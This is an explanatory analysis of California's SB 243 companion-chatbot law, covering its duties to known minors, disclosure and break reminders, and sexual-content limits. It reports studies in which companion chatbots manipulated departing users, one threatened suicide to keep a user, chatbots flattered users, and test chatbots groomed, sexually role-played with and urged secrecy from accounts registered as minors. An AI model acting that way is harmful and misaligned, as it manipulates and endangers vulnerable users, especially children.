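# California SB 243's protections for minors who use companion chatbots

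## What the law covers and when its duties to minors begin

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that people can talk to as they would to a friend, mentor or partner. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies that offer these chatbots must tell users in some circumstances that they are talking to a machine, keep a protocol for conversations about suicide, and take extra steps for users they know to be under 18. New York passed a companion chatbot law earlier in 2025, but SB 243 was the first such law with protections specific to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed Adam's Law (SB 1119), which replaces the duties tied to known minors with broader ones.

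Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, wrote SB 243 with cases like Sewell Setzer III's in mind. Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. A wrongful-death suit alleges that he had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which 72% of teens had used a companion chatbot.

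### Which chatbots and which companies

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers any AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across conversations. The duties fall on the operator, the person or company that makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The definition does not depend on where the company is located or who trained the underlying model, so a small firm that builds a companion app on a model rented from a large laboratory is an operator.

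Three kinds of product fall outside the law:

- bots used only for customer service, a business's own operations, productivity and analysis tied to source information, internal research, or technical assistance;
- video game bots that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone smart speakers that sustain no relationship across conversations and are unlikely to draw an emotional response from the user.

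None of these exclusions obviously applies to a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini. ZwillGen's law firm commentary *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) bases this point on the words "capable of" in the definition. Under that wording, coverage depends on what the system can do, whatever the company designed it for. If a user can prompt an assistant to act like a person and keep the conversation going over many turns, the law probably covers that assistant.

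TechNet, a technology trade association, objected to this definition, asking whether a chatbot that runs a mock job interview would be meeting a "social need." Staff replied in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), written for a July hearing. They took "social needs" from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who used it to mean belonging through friendship, romance and family. A mock interview would not normally count, but a chatbot that begins to replace a core relationship would. The staff cited a newspaper profile of a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT and called it essential to include general-purpose models.

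A committee analysis does not bind a court, and later amendments gave the makers of general assistants a new argument for exemption. In July the business exemption covered only customer service, while the enacted version adds productivity and analysis. But to qualify, a bot must still be used *only* for such purposes, and people also consult general assistants about personal matters such as break-ups. The Future of Privacy Forum expects continuing uncertainty over general-purpose tools. That seems right for borderline cases, such as a tutoring program or a coding helper with a friendly manner, but the law seems likely to cover the big assistants with memory and adjustable personalities.

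Once a chatbot is covered, the operator owes some duties to everyone and others only to known minors.

| Duty | Whom it protects | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human | Every user | 22602(a) |
| Protocol against suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services | Every user | 22602(b) |
| Annual report to the state Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 1, 2027 | Every user | 22603 |
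| Suitability warning | Every user | 22604 |
| AI disclosure, whether or not anyone would be misled | Known minors | 22602(c)(1) |
| Break reminder at least every three hours | Known minors | 22602(c)(2) |
| Reasonable measures against some sexually explicit output | Known minors | 22602(c)(3) |

The suicide protocol therefore still applies to a 15-year-old whose age the operator does not know, as it does to an adult, but the protections in the last three rows do not.

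### How the bill narrowed

For most of its time in the legislature, SB 243 had no separate duties to known minors. The version of March 28, 2025, which the Senate Judiciary Committee reviewed in *Companion chatbots* (2025), treated all users alike. It required operators to notify users that the chatbot was not human at the start of every conversation and at least every three hours after that. Operators also had to submit to regular third-party audits and take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use.

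The rule on rewards addressed the product's design. Random rewards keep people returning more effectively than predictable ones, which is how slot machines work. For chatbots, the Assembly privacy committee's staff gave the example of an unprompted message reading "I miss you". The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics focused its letter of support on this provision and warned that such techniques lead to compulsive use, especially among minors.

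The Senate passed the bill 28 to 5 on June 3 with these parts in place, and the July 3 version kept them. On September 4, six days before the Assembly's final vote, amendments substantially changed the bill. They removed the rule on rewards and the audit requirement, ended the three-hour reminder for adults, and required the opening notice only where a reasonable person would be misled. Operators no longer had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users or how often a chatbot raised the subject. Instead, they would report the number of crisis referrals, starting in July 2027. The amendments also exempted video games and smart speakers. An Assembly floor analysis, the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), noted that the bill had lost some support because of the changes, and the Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) described them as changes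 that "significantly narrow" the bill's requirements.

The September 4 amendments that removed the bill's attempt to change how companion chatbots keep people engaged also gave minors a few rules of their own. All of section 22602(c) dates from these amendments, including the message to take a break and the measures against sexually explicit output, which had no counterpart in the March and July versions. The July version required the suicide protocol to address what users expressed, while the final text requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot itself from producing suicidal content.

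Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group that had backed the bill, thought this was a bad trade. In *SB 243*, a letter to Padilla dated September 7, its executive director, Sacha Haworth (2025), withdrew the group's support for four reasons: weaker protections, including the new dependence on operators knowing a minor's age; industry-friendly exemptions; the loss of independent audits; and the long wait for reporting. Haworth told the press that the bill was now "worse than doing nothing." KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* reported that the pediatricians' California branch also withdrew its support. The article gives the general complaint that the legislature had watered the bill down, but no detailed statement from the pediatricians. They probably withdrew because the bill no longer contained the provision they had praised in their spring letter.

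Three groups remained on the Senate's list of supporters on September 10: the California State Association of Psychiatrists, the National AI Youth Council and the California Initiative on Technology and Democracy. The list is weaker evidence of support for the final text than it appears, because the psychiatrists, in their letter as the Senate Rules Committee printed it, commend reporting on suicidal ideation detected among minors, which the amended bill did not require. The printed opposition was also out of date. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was still criticizing the rule on rewards a week after its deletion. After the signing, Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, another advocacy group, gave a clearer sign of continuing support when he called the law "an important first step" in a California Senate press release.

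Padilla similarly argued that the bill was a beginning and had to be one the legislature would pass and the governor would sign. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records that the bill passed the Assembly 59 to 1 on September 10 and the Senate 33 to 3 the next day. Several of the disappointed groups moved their support to AB 1064, a stricter bill on chatbots and children, which Newsom vetoed.

### When an operator "knows"

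The three duties to minors apply to "a user that the operator knows is a minor." The statute does not define "knows" or require an operator to ask for a birth date, check an identity document or estimate anyone's age. Some early coverage got this wrong. *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* (Rowe, 2025) listed an age verification requirement among the law's main standards. The error may come from a separate bill on age signals that Newsom signed at the same time.

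Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge, which is awareness of a fact, from constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone who should have known the fact from the circumstances. California's consumer privacy law takes a position between the two by treating a business that "willfully disregards" a consumer's age as if it had actual knowledge. The Senate Judiciary Committee described this rule when it reviewed the age-signal bill. Under the rule, a business cannot avoid responsibility by deliberately ignoring a consumer's age, but it does not have to investigate that age.

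SB 243 has no such clause. Because the legislature had written one into the privacy law, a court could well treat the omission as deliberate and read "knows" as actual knowledge. Haworth reads it that way in the letter and puts "actual knowledge" in quotation marks, although the phrase is not in the section.

A later bill makes it less clear what SB 243 means by "knows". In January 2026 Padilla proposed a follow-up, SB 300, that would apply the duties when an operator has "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) described the change as an expansion of SB 243's protections. That description is odd, because the new wording would expand nothing if "knows" already meant actual knowledge, and would reduce protection if it meant constructive knowledge. A plausible explanation is that SB 300 borrows the phrase from the age-signal law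 to tie the two statutes together. The committee's analysis lists that law among the existing rules but does not explain the connection.

Suppose a 15-year-old boy signs up for a companion app and enters a birth date that would make him 18.

When a minor registers with a false age, the law's duties to minors do not yet apply under any interpretation of its knowledge requirement. The operator's only information about the user's age is false, and even constructive knowledge requires circumstances that point to the real age, which are absent at registration.

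A week later he tells the chatbot that he is dreading a test in his ninth-grade biology class. American ninth graders are mostly 14 or 15. On a constructive-knowledge reading, the duties begin here, because a reasonable operator should have concluded from the message that he is a minor. On an actual-knowledge reading, they probably do not. The operator's servers store the message and the model has processed it, but no employee has read it and no system has recorded it as a fact about his age. A plaintiff would argue that a company knows what its own chatbot has been told, and would press the point harder if the chatbot had stored his school year in its memory. Under a willful-disregard rule, the answer depends on why nobody noticed. The duties would apply to an operator that had seen many such remarks and chosen to ignore them, but might not apply to one that had never thought about the issue.

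Then the operator's age-prediction system, software that guesses age from how people write and behave, flags the account as probably under 18. The constructive reading already applied before the flag. Willful disregard now applies too if the operator ignores the flag, and the case for actual knowledge is strong because the conclusion is the operator's own. The operator can still argue that a prediction is only a probability. That argument is fair at 55% confidence but poor at 95%, and it largely fails if the company has already acted on the flag, for example by moving the boy to its teen settings.

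Depending on how the law is read, the boy gets his first break reminder either after the biology remark or after the flag. If the operator never built an age-prediction system, he may never get a reminder under the narrowest reading. ZwillGen, which advises companies, does not claim to know which reading regulators will choose. Its lawyers suggest that operators decide in advance how to treat chat histories with clear signs of a user's age, and consider applying the protections for minors when such signs appear.

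### Not knowing, and the price of finding out

Haworth complained that history had shown operators can "easily ignore" an actual-knowledge rule. The rule also gives a company concerned only with cost a reason not to find out which users are minors. A company that doesn't ask about age or build detection has few known minors, and so few duties under section 22602(c), while one that invests in detection takes on those duties and the risk of being sued for failing to meet them.

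The industry argues that the alternatives to the law's "knows" standard are worse. TechNet's coalition argued in July 2025 that disclosures to minors would force platforms to know "with certainty" who was a minor, and that age verification was intrusive and expensive. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection could dismiss this objection because the bill then required only a warning to everyone, with no disclosures to minors. Two months later the legislature added duties to minors, which made the objection relevant. The "knows" standard is probably a compromise, meant to protect some minors without checking the age of every adult.

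A constructive standard would also threaten privacy. To avoid the charge that it should have known a user was a minor, an operator would have reason to search everyone's conversations for clues about age, and conversations with a companion are highly private. The breadth of the definition makes this worse. Robert Boykin of TechNet told legislators that the bill would cover general-purpose systems such as Gemini and perhaps education software, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025). If it does, the operators of those products would have the same incentive to search.

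These are good arguments against compulsory identity checks and against making operators search through chats, but they are much weaker as a defence of an operator that ignores information it already has showing that a user is a minor. A willful-disregard clause like the one in the privacy law would have covered that operator without requiring any new data collection, so its absence is hard to justify on privacy grounds. Adam's Law is more drastic. It requires operators to determine every user's age or protect everyone as a minor, according to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*.

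### Age signals from 2027

The Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) will soon give operators much of the information they lack about users' ages. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, and the legislature amended it in September 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, a date that was still on schedule when Alajaji (2026) wrote about the law for EFF in late November, in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*.

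Under the amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), when someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system prompts the account holder, who must be an adult or the user's parent or guardian, for the age or birth date of the device's primary user. The system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When the user downloads and launches an app, its developer must request this bracket, which the act calls a signal. Under the act, a developer that receives the signal has "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, "even if the developer willfully disregards the signal."

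Once an operator's app receives a signal that a user is under 18, the operator has little room to dispute that it "knows" the user is a minor. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye, points out that the act does not itself tell developers what to do about a young user. But the act does require them to use the signal to comply with other laws, which include section 22602(c) for as long as it remains in force. Legislative staff had this use in mind, observing in an Assembly analysis that existing privacy limits apply only when a business actually knows a person's age and that a signal could provide that knowledge.

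If the 15-year-old's mother set up his phone with his real birth date, the companion app receives a signal that he is in the 13-to-15 age bracket when he first opens it, so the operator knows he is a minor before he types anything. His false birth date should make no difference, because developers must treat the signal as the primary indicator of age.

If he set up the phone himself and claimed to be an adult, the operator has an official but incorrect signal that he is 18 or over. It must set that signal aside only if it has "clear and convincing" internal information that he is a minor, which it may not willfully disregard. The act's examples of such information all come from an account holder, who either told the developer a user's age or chose certain settings. The list is not exhaustive, but one remark about ninth-grade biology would probably fall short, and a flag from an age-prediction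 system might or might not be enough. On a constructive reading of SB 243, that remark could have triggered the duties, but an adult signal gives the operator a stronger defense than it had before.

Developers will not receive a useful age signal for some users. A developer must request a signal when an app is downloaded and launched, so a teenager who uses a chatbot only in a web browser may never trigger that duty. The question of what "knows" means would then matter again. Signals describe a device's primary user, and the act imposes no liability when someone else uses a shared device. For devices set up before 2027, operating system providers have until July 1, 2027, to offer a way to enter an age.

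In a July 2026 article, EFF (2026) called the act unconstitutional and a threat to privacy and to young people's access to lawful speech. EFF had argued in March that once a signal gives a service actual knowledge of a user's age, the service may face claims under other laws and respond by censoring what young users can see. That knowledge would also make it harder for companion chatbot operators to avoid SB 243's duties to minors.

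## AI disclosure, break reminders and the suitability warning

Four of SB 243's duties are notices. The general AI notice and the suitability warning are for all users, and the AI disclosure and break reminder are for known minors.

### Telling users that the chatbot is AI

The general notice in section 22602(a) is required only if "a reasonable person" would be misled into believing the chatbot is human. The operator must then tell the user, clearly and conspicuously, that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, a memo by Levi, McTigue and Slawe of the law firm Skadden, points out that the law does not clarify how to apply this test. An app that advertises itself as an AI friend probably misleads no reasonable adult, so its operator may not have to give adults the notice. A character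 that insists she is a real woman is more likely to mislead users and therefore require the notice. The Skadden lawyers suggest giving the notice even where many users would realize the chatbot is not human, because an operator that wrongly omits it could be sued.

Section 22602(c)(1) requires operators to tell users they know are minors that they are interacting with AI, whether or not a "reasonable person" would be misled. This could matter for a 13-year-old who believes a character's story that an adult would not, since the "reasonable person" test for the general notice makes no express allowance for age. The disclosure duty to known minors is weaker in other ways. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the general notice and the break reminder to be "clear and conspicuous", but does not say the same of this disclosure. It also sets no time for the disclosure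 and does not require the operator to repeat it, so one line on a sign-up screen might be enough.

Neither provision prohibits a chatbot from claiming to be human, but if the claim is convincing, the operator must notify the user that the chatbot is not human. In an interview with Kokal (2026) for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, argued for prohibiting chatbots from lying about their status and companies from marketing them ambiguously.

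Few adults seem to need a notice telling them that a chatbot is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot and then asked whom they had been talking to. In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98–99% answered that it was an AI chatbot. But a researcher quoted in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) says that some users do not know that chatbots "are not real".

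### The break reminder

The operator must give a known minor a reminder at least every three hours "for continuing companion chatbot interactions". The reminder must tell the minor to take a break and state that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026) reports that New York requires companion platforms to remind all users every three hours, and that the notice must also state that the AI cannot feel human emotion.

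Users can dismiss the reminder that California requires and continue chatting immediately. The law does not require a pause, a lockout or a message to a parent, and the chatbot does not have to change its behavior after the reminder appears.

Operators must provide the reminder "by default", a phrase the statute does not explain. A default is normally a setting that applies until someone changes it, so an operator could argue that a 14-year-old may switch the reminders off. A plaintiff would answer that the phrase only means the minor does not have to switch them on. The operator has the better textual argument, because the legislature used "by default" for this duty but not for the other two duties to known minors, which suggests that the phrase changes the duty. If the operator is right, nothing in the section restricts the choice to switch reminders off to parents.

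The word "continuing" is harder to apply. People pause during a three-hour chat, and the statute does not say how long a pause must be to end an interaction. Researchers who study chatbot use have to choose a cut-off. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, starts a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity and then repeats the analysis with 60 and 90 minutes. Its main results hardly change, but under SB 243 the choice of cut-off can determine whether a child gets any reminder.

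Suppose the operator knows that the 15-year-old from the earlier example is a minor. One Saturday he chats from noon to 7:00 without a real pause. The next Saturday he chats in three sessions of two and a half hours, starting at noon, 3:45 and 7:30, with 75 minutes between sessions.

| How the operator runs the clock | One seven-hour session | Three sessions of 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| It restarts after a pause of 30 or 60 minutes | 2 reminders (3:00, 6:00) | None |
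| It stops during a pause and resumes when he returns | 2 reminders (3:00, 6:00) | 2 reminders (4:15, 8:30) |
| It keeps running unless a pause reaches 90 minutes | 2 reminders (3:00, 6:00) | 3 reminders (3:00, 6:00, 9:00) |

On the second Saturday he chats for half an hour longer than on the first, but he gets no reminders if the clock restarts after each break. If the clock keeps running, the first reminder falls due while he is away, and the operator would have to send it to his phone or hold it until he comes back. A break could also affect the reminders in the seven-hour session. If he stopped for a 35-minute dinner at 2:45 and the operator restarted the clock after 30 minutes of inactivity, he would get only one reminder, at 6:20.

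The text gives some support to each side. "Continuing" most naturally describes something unbroken, which favors a clock that restarts. But the statute defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions", where an interaction seems to be one conversation among several. On that reading, "continuing companion chatbot interactions" could mean an ongoing series of conversations. The plural also matters on platforms with many characters. If the clock ran separately for each character, a teenager who switched every two hours could chat all day without a reminder.

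Operators will probably prefer the restarting clock, since it is a fair reading of the rule and interrupts users least often. Adding up the day's use would serve the rule's purpose better, and would cost little extra for a company that already logs when its users are active.

### Three hours and teenagers' actual use

There seem to be no good public data on how long teenagers' sessions with companion chatbots last, and the best measurements are daily totals. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) measured use on the devices of 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. About a third of the children, and half of those aged 15 to 17, had used a generative AI app. Users spent a mean of 2.37 minutes a day on these apps and a median of about 11 seconds. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day,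 just under three hours.

These figures underestimate the time children spend with a companion. The researchers mostly counted time when a child was typing, but much of a companion conversation is reading or listening. ChatGPT dominated the sample, and only 128 children used Character.AI, a platform on which people talk to user-created characters. The children's families had all installed Aura, a parental monitoring app, so these children may have chatted less than others. (Aura's chief medical officer, Scott Kollins, is one of the study's authors, according to Aura (2026).) Still, the corrections would have to be enormous to bring the typical teenager near a three-hour session.

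*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the companion platform Character.AI, cites company co-founder Noam Shazeer's figure of about two hours a day for the average active user. It also mentions reports of teenagers who spend seven. Shazeer's figure covers users of all ages, and he has an interest in reporting a high number. Even if he is right, the average user would not reach three hours in a day, let alone in one sitting. The three-hour break reminder therefore concerns a small group of very heavy users, and it would miss those who spread their hours over the day if the clock restarts between sessions.

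The evidence that long sittings are the main sign of trouble is weak, which weakens the case for timed break reminders. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 of them described themselves as dependent. Respondents reported how long ago they had started using chatbots, how their use had changed, how often they used them, and how long they stayed in a single sitting. Only frequency and change in use differed between the dependent group and the rest. The dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week. The researchers contrast this result with current companion chatbot laws, which focus on long sessions.

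The study does not show that session length is harmless. It counted only large differences between the groups, so it could have missed a moderate link with session length. Just five of the dependent participants used chatbots for companionship, and none of the 290 participants was a minor. Total time also seems to matter. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week experiment with 981 people, found worse outcomes among participants who chose to use the chatbot more. The researchers assigned the type of conversation but not the amount, so lonely people may simply have chatted more.

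Surveys of minors have the same problem with cause and effect. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 29% of those aged 13 to 17 used some form of AI every day. Among daily users in the whole sample, 42% said it would be hard to give AI up for a month. Daily users were also more likely to feel lonely at least some of the time (54%, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than monthly or never).

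None of this evidence shows that three hours is a meaningful threshold. If frequency and total use are the better warning signs, a reminder based on total time or number of visits in a day would reach more of the children the legislature was worried about.

### Whether reminders help

Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, published an opinion paper in February 2026 arguing that reminding people that a chatbot is not human may fail or do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they first argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know the chatbots are not human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not tease them or tell the whole school. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder could strengthen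 the bond.

Their second point is that a person whose only source of comfort is a chatbot may feel more alone when told again that it is not human. At the extreme, they fear that a reminder could feed a wish to leave this world and join the companion in its own, and they cite a young person whose last message before suicide expressed such a wish.

There is good evidence that users can become attached to a companion chatbot even when they know it is artificial. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. People who post about their problems are not typical users, but their posts show that this can happen. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*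 calls this state "dual consciousness" and gives the example of a user of the companion app Replika who knew that "she's an AI" and was still happy with her.

The argument that reminders can cause harm is more speculative. It draws on research on users' feelings and a few tragic cases, and no experiment has shown that a reminder caused such harm. Other experts favor notices. The California State Association of Psychiatrists praised the bill's "clear notifications" in a letter printed by the Senate Rules Committee, and an American Psychological Association panel has encouraged developers to include them. The researchers in the UBC article think that reminders within the chat could help. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't reject all reminders either, but they want research on the wording and on when to withhold one, for example while a user is in distress. SB 243 bases the timing of its reminders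 on elapsed time, regardless of what the conversation is about.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of AI disclosure. In the study, 2,610 adults discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw a banner above the chat the whole time that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot, whether they wanted to use it again, how strongly they believed they had been right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

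Two other groups saw blunter banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. These banners lowered trust slightly but did not reliably change how people judged their own conduct. They also did not change people's feeling of being understood and cared for, which probably keeps many users coming back to a companion chatbot.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that the content of a notice matters more than its prominence. A chatbot arguing for a political position moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's persuasive goal and its instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. SB 243's notices disclose that a chatbot is AI, but not its goal or instructions. A comparable notice on a companion app might tell users that the company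 makes more money when they stay longer, though nobody seems to have tested one.

Both experiments involved adults in a single short conversation, and neither included a break reminder. No published trial appears to have tested these reminders on minors or at three-hour intervals. A break reminder might get some 14-year-olds to stop and eat dinner even if an AI label does not change a person's mind about a quarrel. Better evidence will be hard to obtain. Laestadius told Kokal that ethical approval is difficult because a realistic study would involve people in emotional crisis, and that the chatbot companies hold the data that could answer the question.

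A chatbot may also undermine a break reminder by urging the user to stay. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six popular companion apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the companion replied with a manipulative message, such as "You're leaving already?" or a hint that it had one more thing to say. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though the baseline was probably low, since most people who say goodbye then leave. Participants stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

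Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, heard similar accounts from 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly from people who had written about their relationships online, so the study cannot show how common such behavior is.

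Under SB 243, a companion chatbot can still respond this way to a teenager who has read the reminder and decided to log off. An earlier version of the bill had language against encouraging more use that might have covered such messages, but the legislature deleted it along with the rule on unpredictable rewards.

### The suitability warning

Section 22604 requires operators to disclose to users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The disclosure must appear on the app, the browser or any other format through which a user can reach the platform, so including it only in a separate safety report would not be enough. The statute does not specify when or how often the disclosure must appear, and it does not require it to be clear and conspicuous.

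The suitability warning does not say which minors are at risk, or of what, so it doesn't help a lonely 15-year-old tell whether it applies to him. Parents could make better use of it, but the law requires operators to inform users, and many parents will never open the app. Its main advantage is that operators must give it whether or not they know a user's age.

EFF argued that the warning was unconstitutional. In an objection that the Senate Rules Committee printed, it said the requirement was based on the assumption that all companion chatbots pose risks to minors, when a chatbot is only as good or bad as its programming and training data. EFF called the requirement "overbroad" and predicted that courts would strike it down.

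American courts generally give governments more room to make businesses disclose plain facts about their products than to make them express contested opinions. "This chatbot is AI" is a fact, and EFF's printed objections do not mention that notice. Suitability is a judgment, so the objection to that warning has some force, especially for a company that has built a cautious product and must still post the same warning as everyone else. But the required warning is only that companion chatbots *may* be unsuitable for *some* minors, which is a much weaker claim than the one EFF attacked and would be hard to prove false.

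Notices are worth having even if they help only a few people, because they cost little, are easy to check and don't restrict what the user or the chatbot can say. A company needs a few lines of text and a timer, and a parent can document a missing notice with a screenshot. Ibrahim and colleagues warn, however, that labels may create "a false sense of protection" if they change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence. The suitability warning carries less of that risk than most because it offers so little assurance. A version that named dependence or sexual content as the danger would give families more information, but it would also strengthen EFF's case.

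## Limits on sexually explicit content

Section 22602(c)(3) is the only one of the three duties to known minors that concerns the chatbot's own output. It requires operators to "institute reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" and from "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". The second restriction covers both written and spoken statements.

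### The borrowed federal definition

Both rules depend on the term "sexually explicit conduct", which the California Legislature took from the federal law against child sexual abuse material. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, section 2256 of title 18, the term means any of five kinds of conduct, "actual or simulated":

- sexual intercourse, whether genital, oral or anal;
- bestiality;
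- masturbation;
- sadistic or masochistic abuse;
- lascivious exhibition of the anus, genitals or pubic area.

Federal law uses this list to define child pornography, but its definition also requires that the picture show a minor or appear to show one. SB 243 uses the list without that requirement. Its rule on images therefore covers a picture of two adults having sex when a chatbot shows it to a known minor, even if an adult could lawfully look at it.

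The list leaves out much that a parent would call sexual, such as kissing, undressing and bare breasts. Nudity below the waist counts only if the exhibition is "lascivious", a word section 2256 does not define. The section also has a narrower list for computer-generated images that pass for real minors, but it applies only to one clause of the federal definition of child pornography. The general list therefore almost certainly governs SB 243, though an operator might try to rely on the narrower one because every image a chatbot generates is computer-generated.

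### Four cases

Take the 15-year-old from the earlier examples, and suppose the operator knows his age.

The rule on images applies if the chatbot sends a minor a picture of a couple having sex, even if the minor asked for it. The rule has no exception for cartoons, so it also applies on apps whose characters are drawn.

The rule on urging applies if the chatbot tells the boy that he should have sex with his girlfriend. It probably also applies if the chatbot asks him for a nude photo, because taking one could require him to do something on the federal list. Indirect pressure is harder to classify. ZwillGen paraphrases the rule as a ban on "encouraging" minors, but a chatbot can encourage a boy by praising his maturity or treating sex at 15 as normal, without "directly stating" that he should have it.

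Suppose the chatbot writes a sex scene between its character and a boy's, and never urges the boy to do anything outside the story. The rule on images does not seem to cover this scene, because if words on a screen counted as "visual", the term would exclude little except speech. A plaintiff could more plausibly rely on the word "simulated" and argue that if the chatbot's character invites the boy's character into bed, the chatbot has arguably told a minor to engage in simulated intercourse. The operator would answer that "simulated" describes acts faked for a camera, and that the invitation was to a fictional character. The operator would probably win, but its case would be weaker if the story used the boy's own name and age.

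Finally, the chatbot tells him that it loves him, acts jealous of his girlfriend, and asks him to keep the relationship secret from his mother. Neither rule applies, because nothing in the conversation is on the federal list of sexually explicit conduct.

### What "reasonable measures" requires

The statute does not define "reasonable measures". It requires operators to put safeguards in place, so a prohibited output does not by itself prove a violation. This matters because a chatbot can give a harmless reply to a message one day and a prohibited reply to the same message the next, and testing cannot rule this out. If a large platform's chatbots would otherwise produce 100,000 prohibited outputs a year for known minors, and its filters stop 99.9% of them, 100 still get through, but the operator may still have complied. An operator with no safeguards breaches the duty even before a minor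 sees anything prohibited, although nobody can sue without an injury.

A court would probably ask, as in other negligence cases, how serious and foreseeable the harm was and how burdensome better precautions would have been. It might look at whether the operator had tested the chatbot on accounts registered to minors, in both long and short conversations, and whether it repeated the tests after changing the model. Filters that covered the operator's own characters but not those made by users would count against the operator, as would many unanswered complaints.

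A letter to AI companies from 42 Attorneys General (2025) lists 16 safeguards. Several could serve as a checklist, including safety tests before release, independent audits, child-safety impact assessments, public logs of incidents and corrections, and conversations tailored to the user's age. Most of the list concerns flattering or delusional output, the letter has no legal force under SB 243, and California's attorney general did not sign it. Still, a company that received the letter would struggle to argue that it was unaware of these precautions.

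Until there is a lawsuit, outsiders will find it hard to judge an operator's safeguards against sexual content. SB 243 requires operators to publish details of their suicide protocol but not of these safeguards, and the legislature removed an audit requirement from the bill before passing it.

### Documented exchanges with minors

*Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) gives the fullest account of a test. ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group, produced it with another group, the Heat Initiative. Adult researchers created Character.AI accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. Each account had a minor's birth date, though the 12-year-old's gave her age as 13, the platform's minimum. For each child, the researchers picked ten chatbots that would appeal to someone of that age and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each chatbot for 15 minutes and stated the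 child's age within the first five minutes. They then held longer conversations with the 26 chatbots that had introduced their own ideas and expressed curiosity about the user.

In about 50 hours, the researchers logged 669 harmful responses. They classed 296 of these, about one every ten minutes, as grooming or sexual exploitation, all from chatbots playing adults. The characters flirted with the children, kissed and undressed them in the story, and took part in simulated sexual acts. Several told the child to hide the relationship from their parents.

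The test showed that the platform could produce this material for accounts it had registered as minors', but these figures do not show how often real teenagers have such conversations. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, dropped the dullest chatbots after the first round, and worked for a group that campaigns on the issue. In December 2024, months before the test, Character.AI had announced new limits on what its chatbots could produce for teenagers. Under SB 243, a company in that position could point to its measures, but it would have to explain why they were reasonable when they failed this often.

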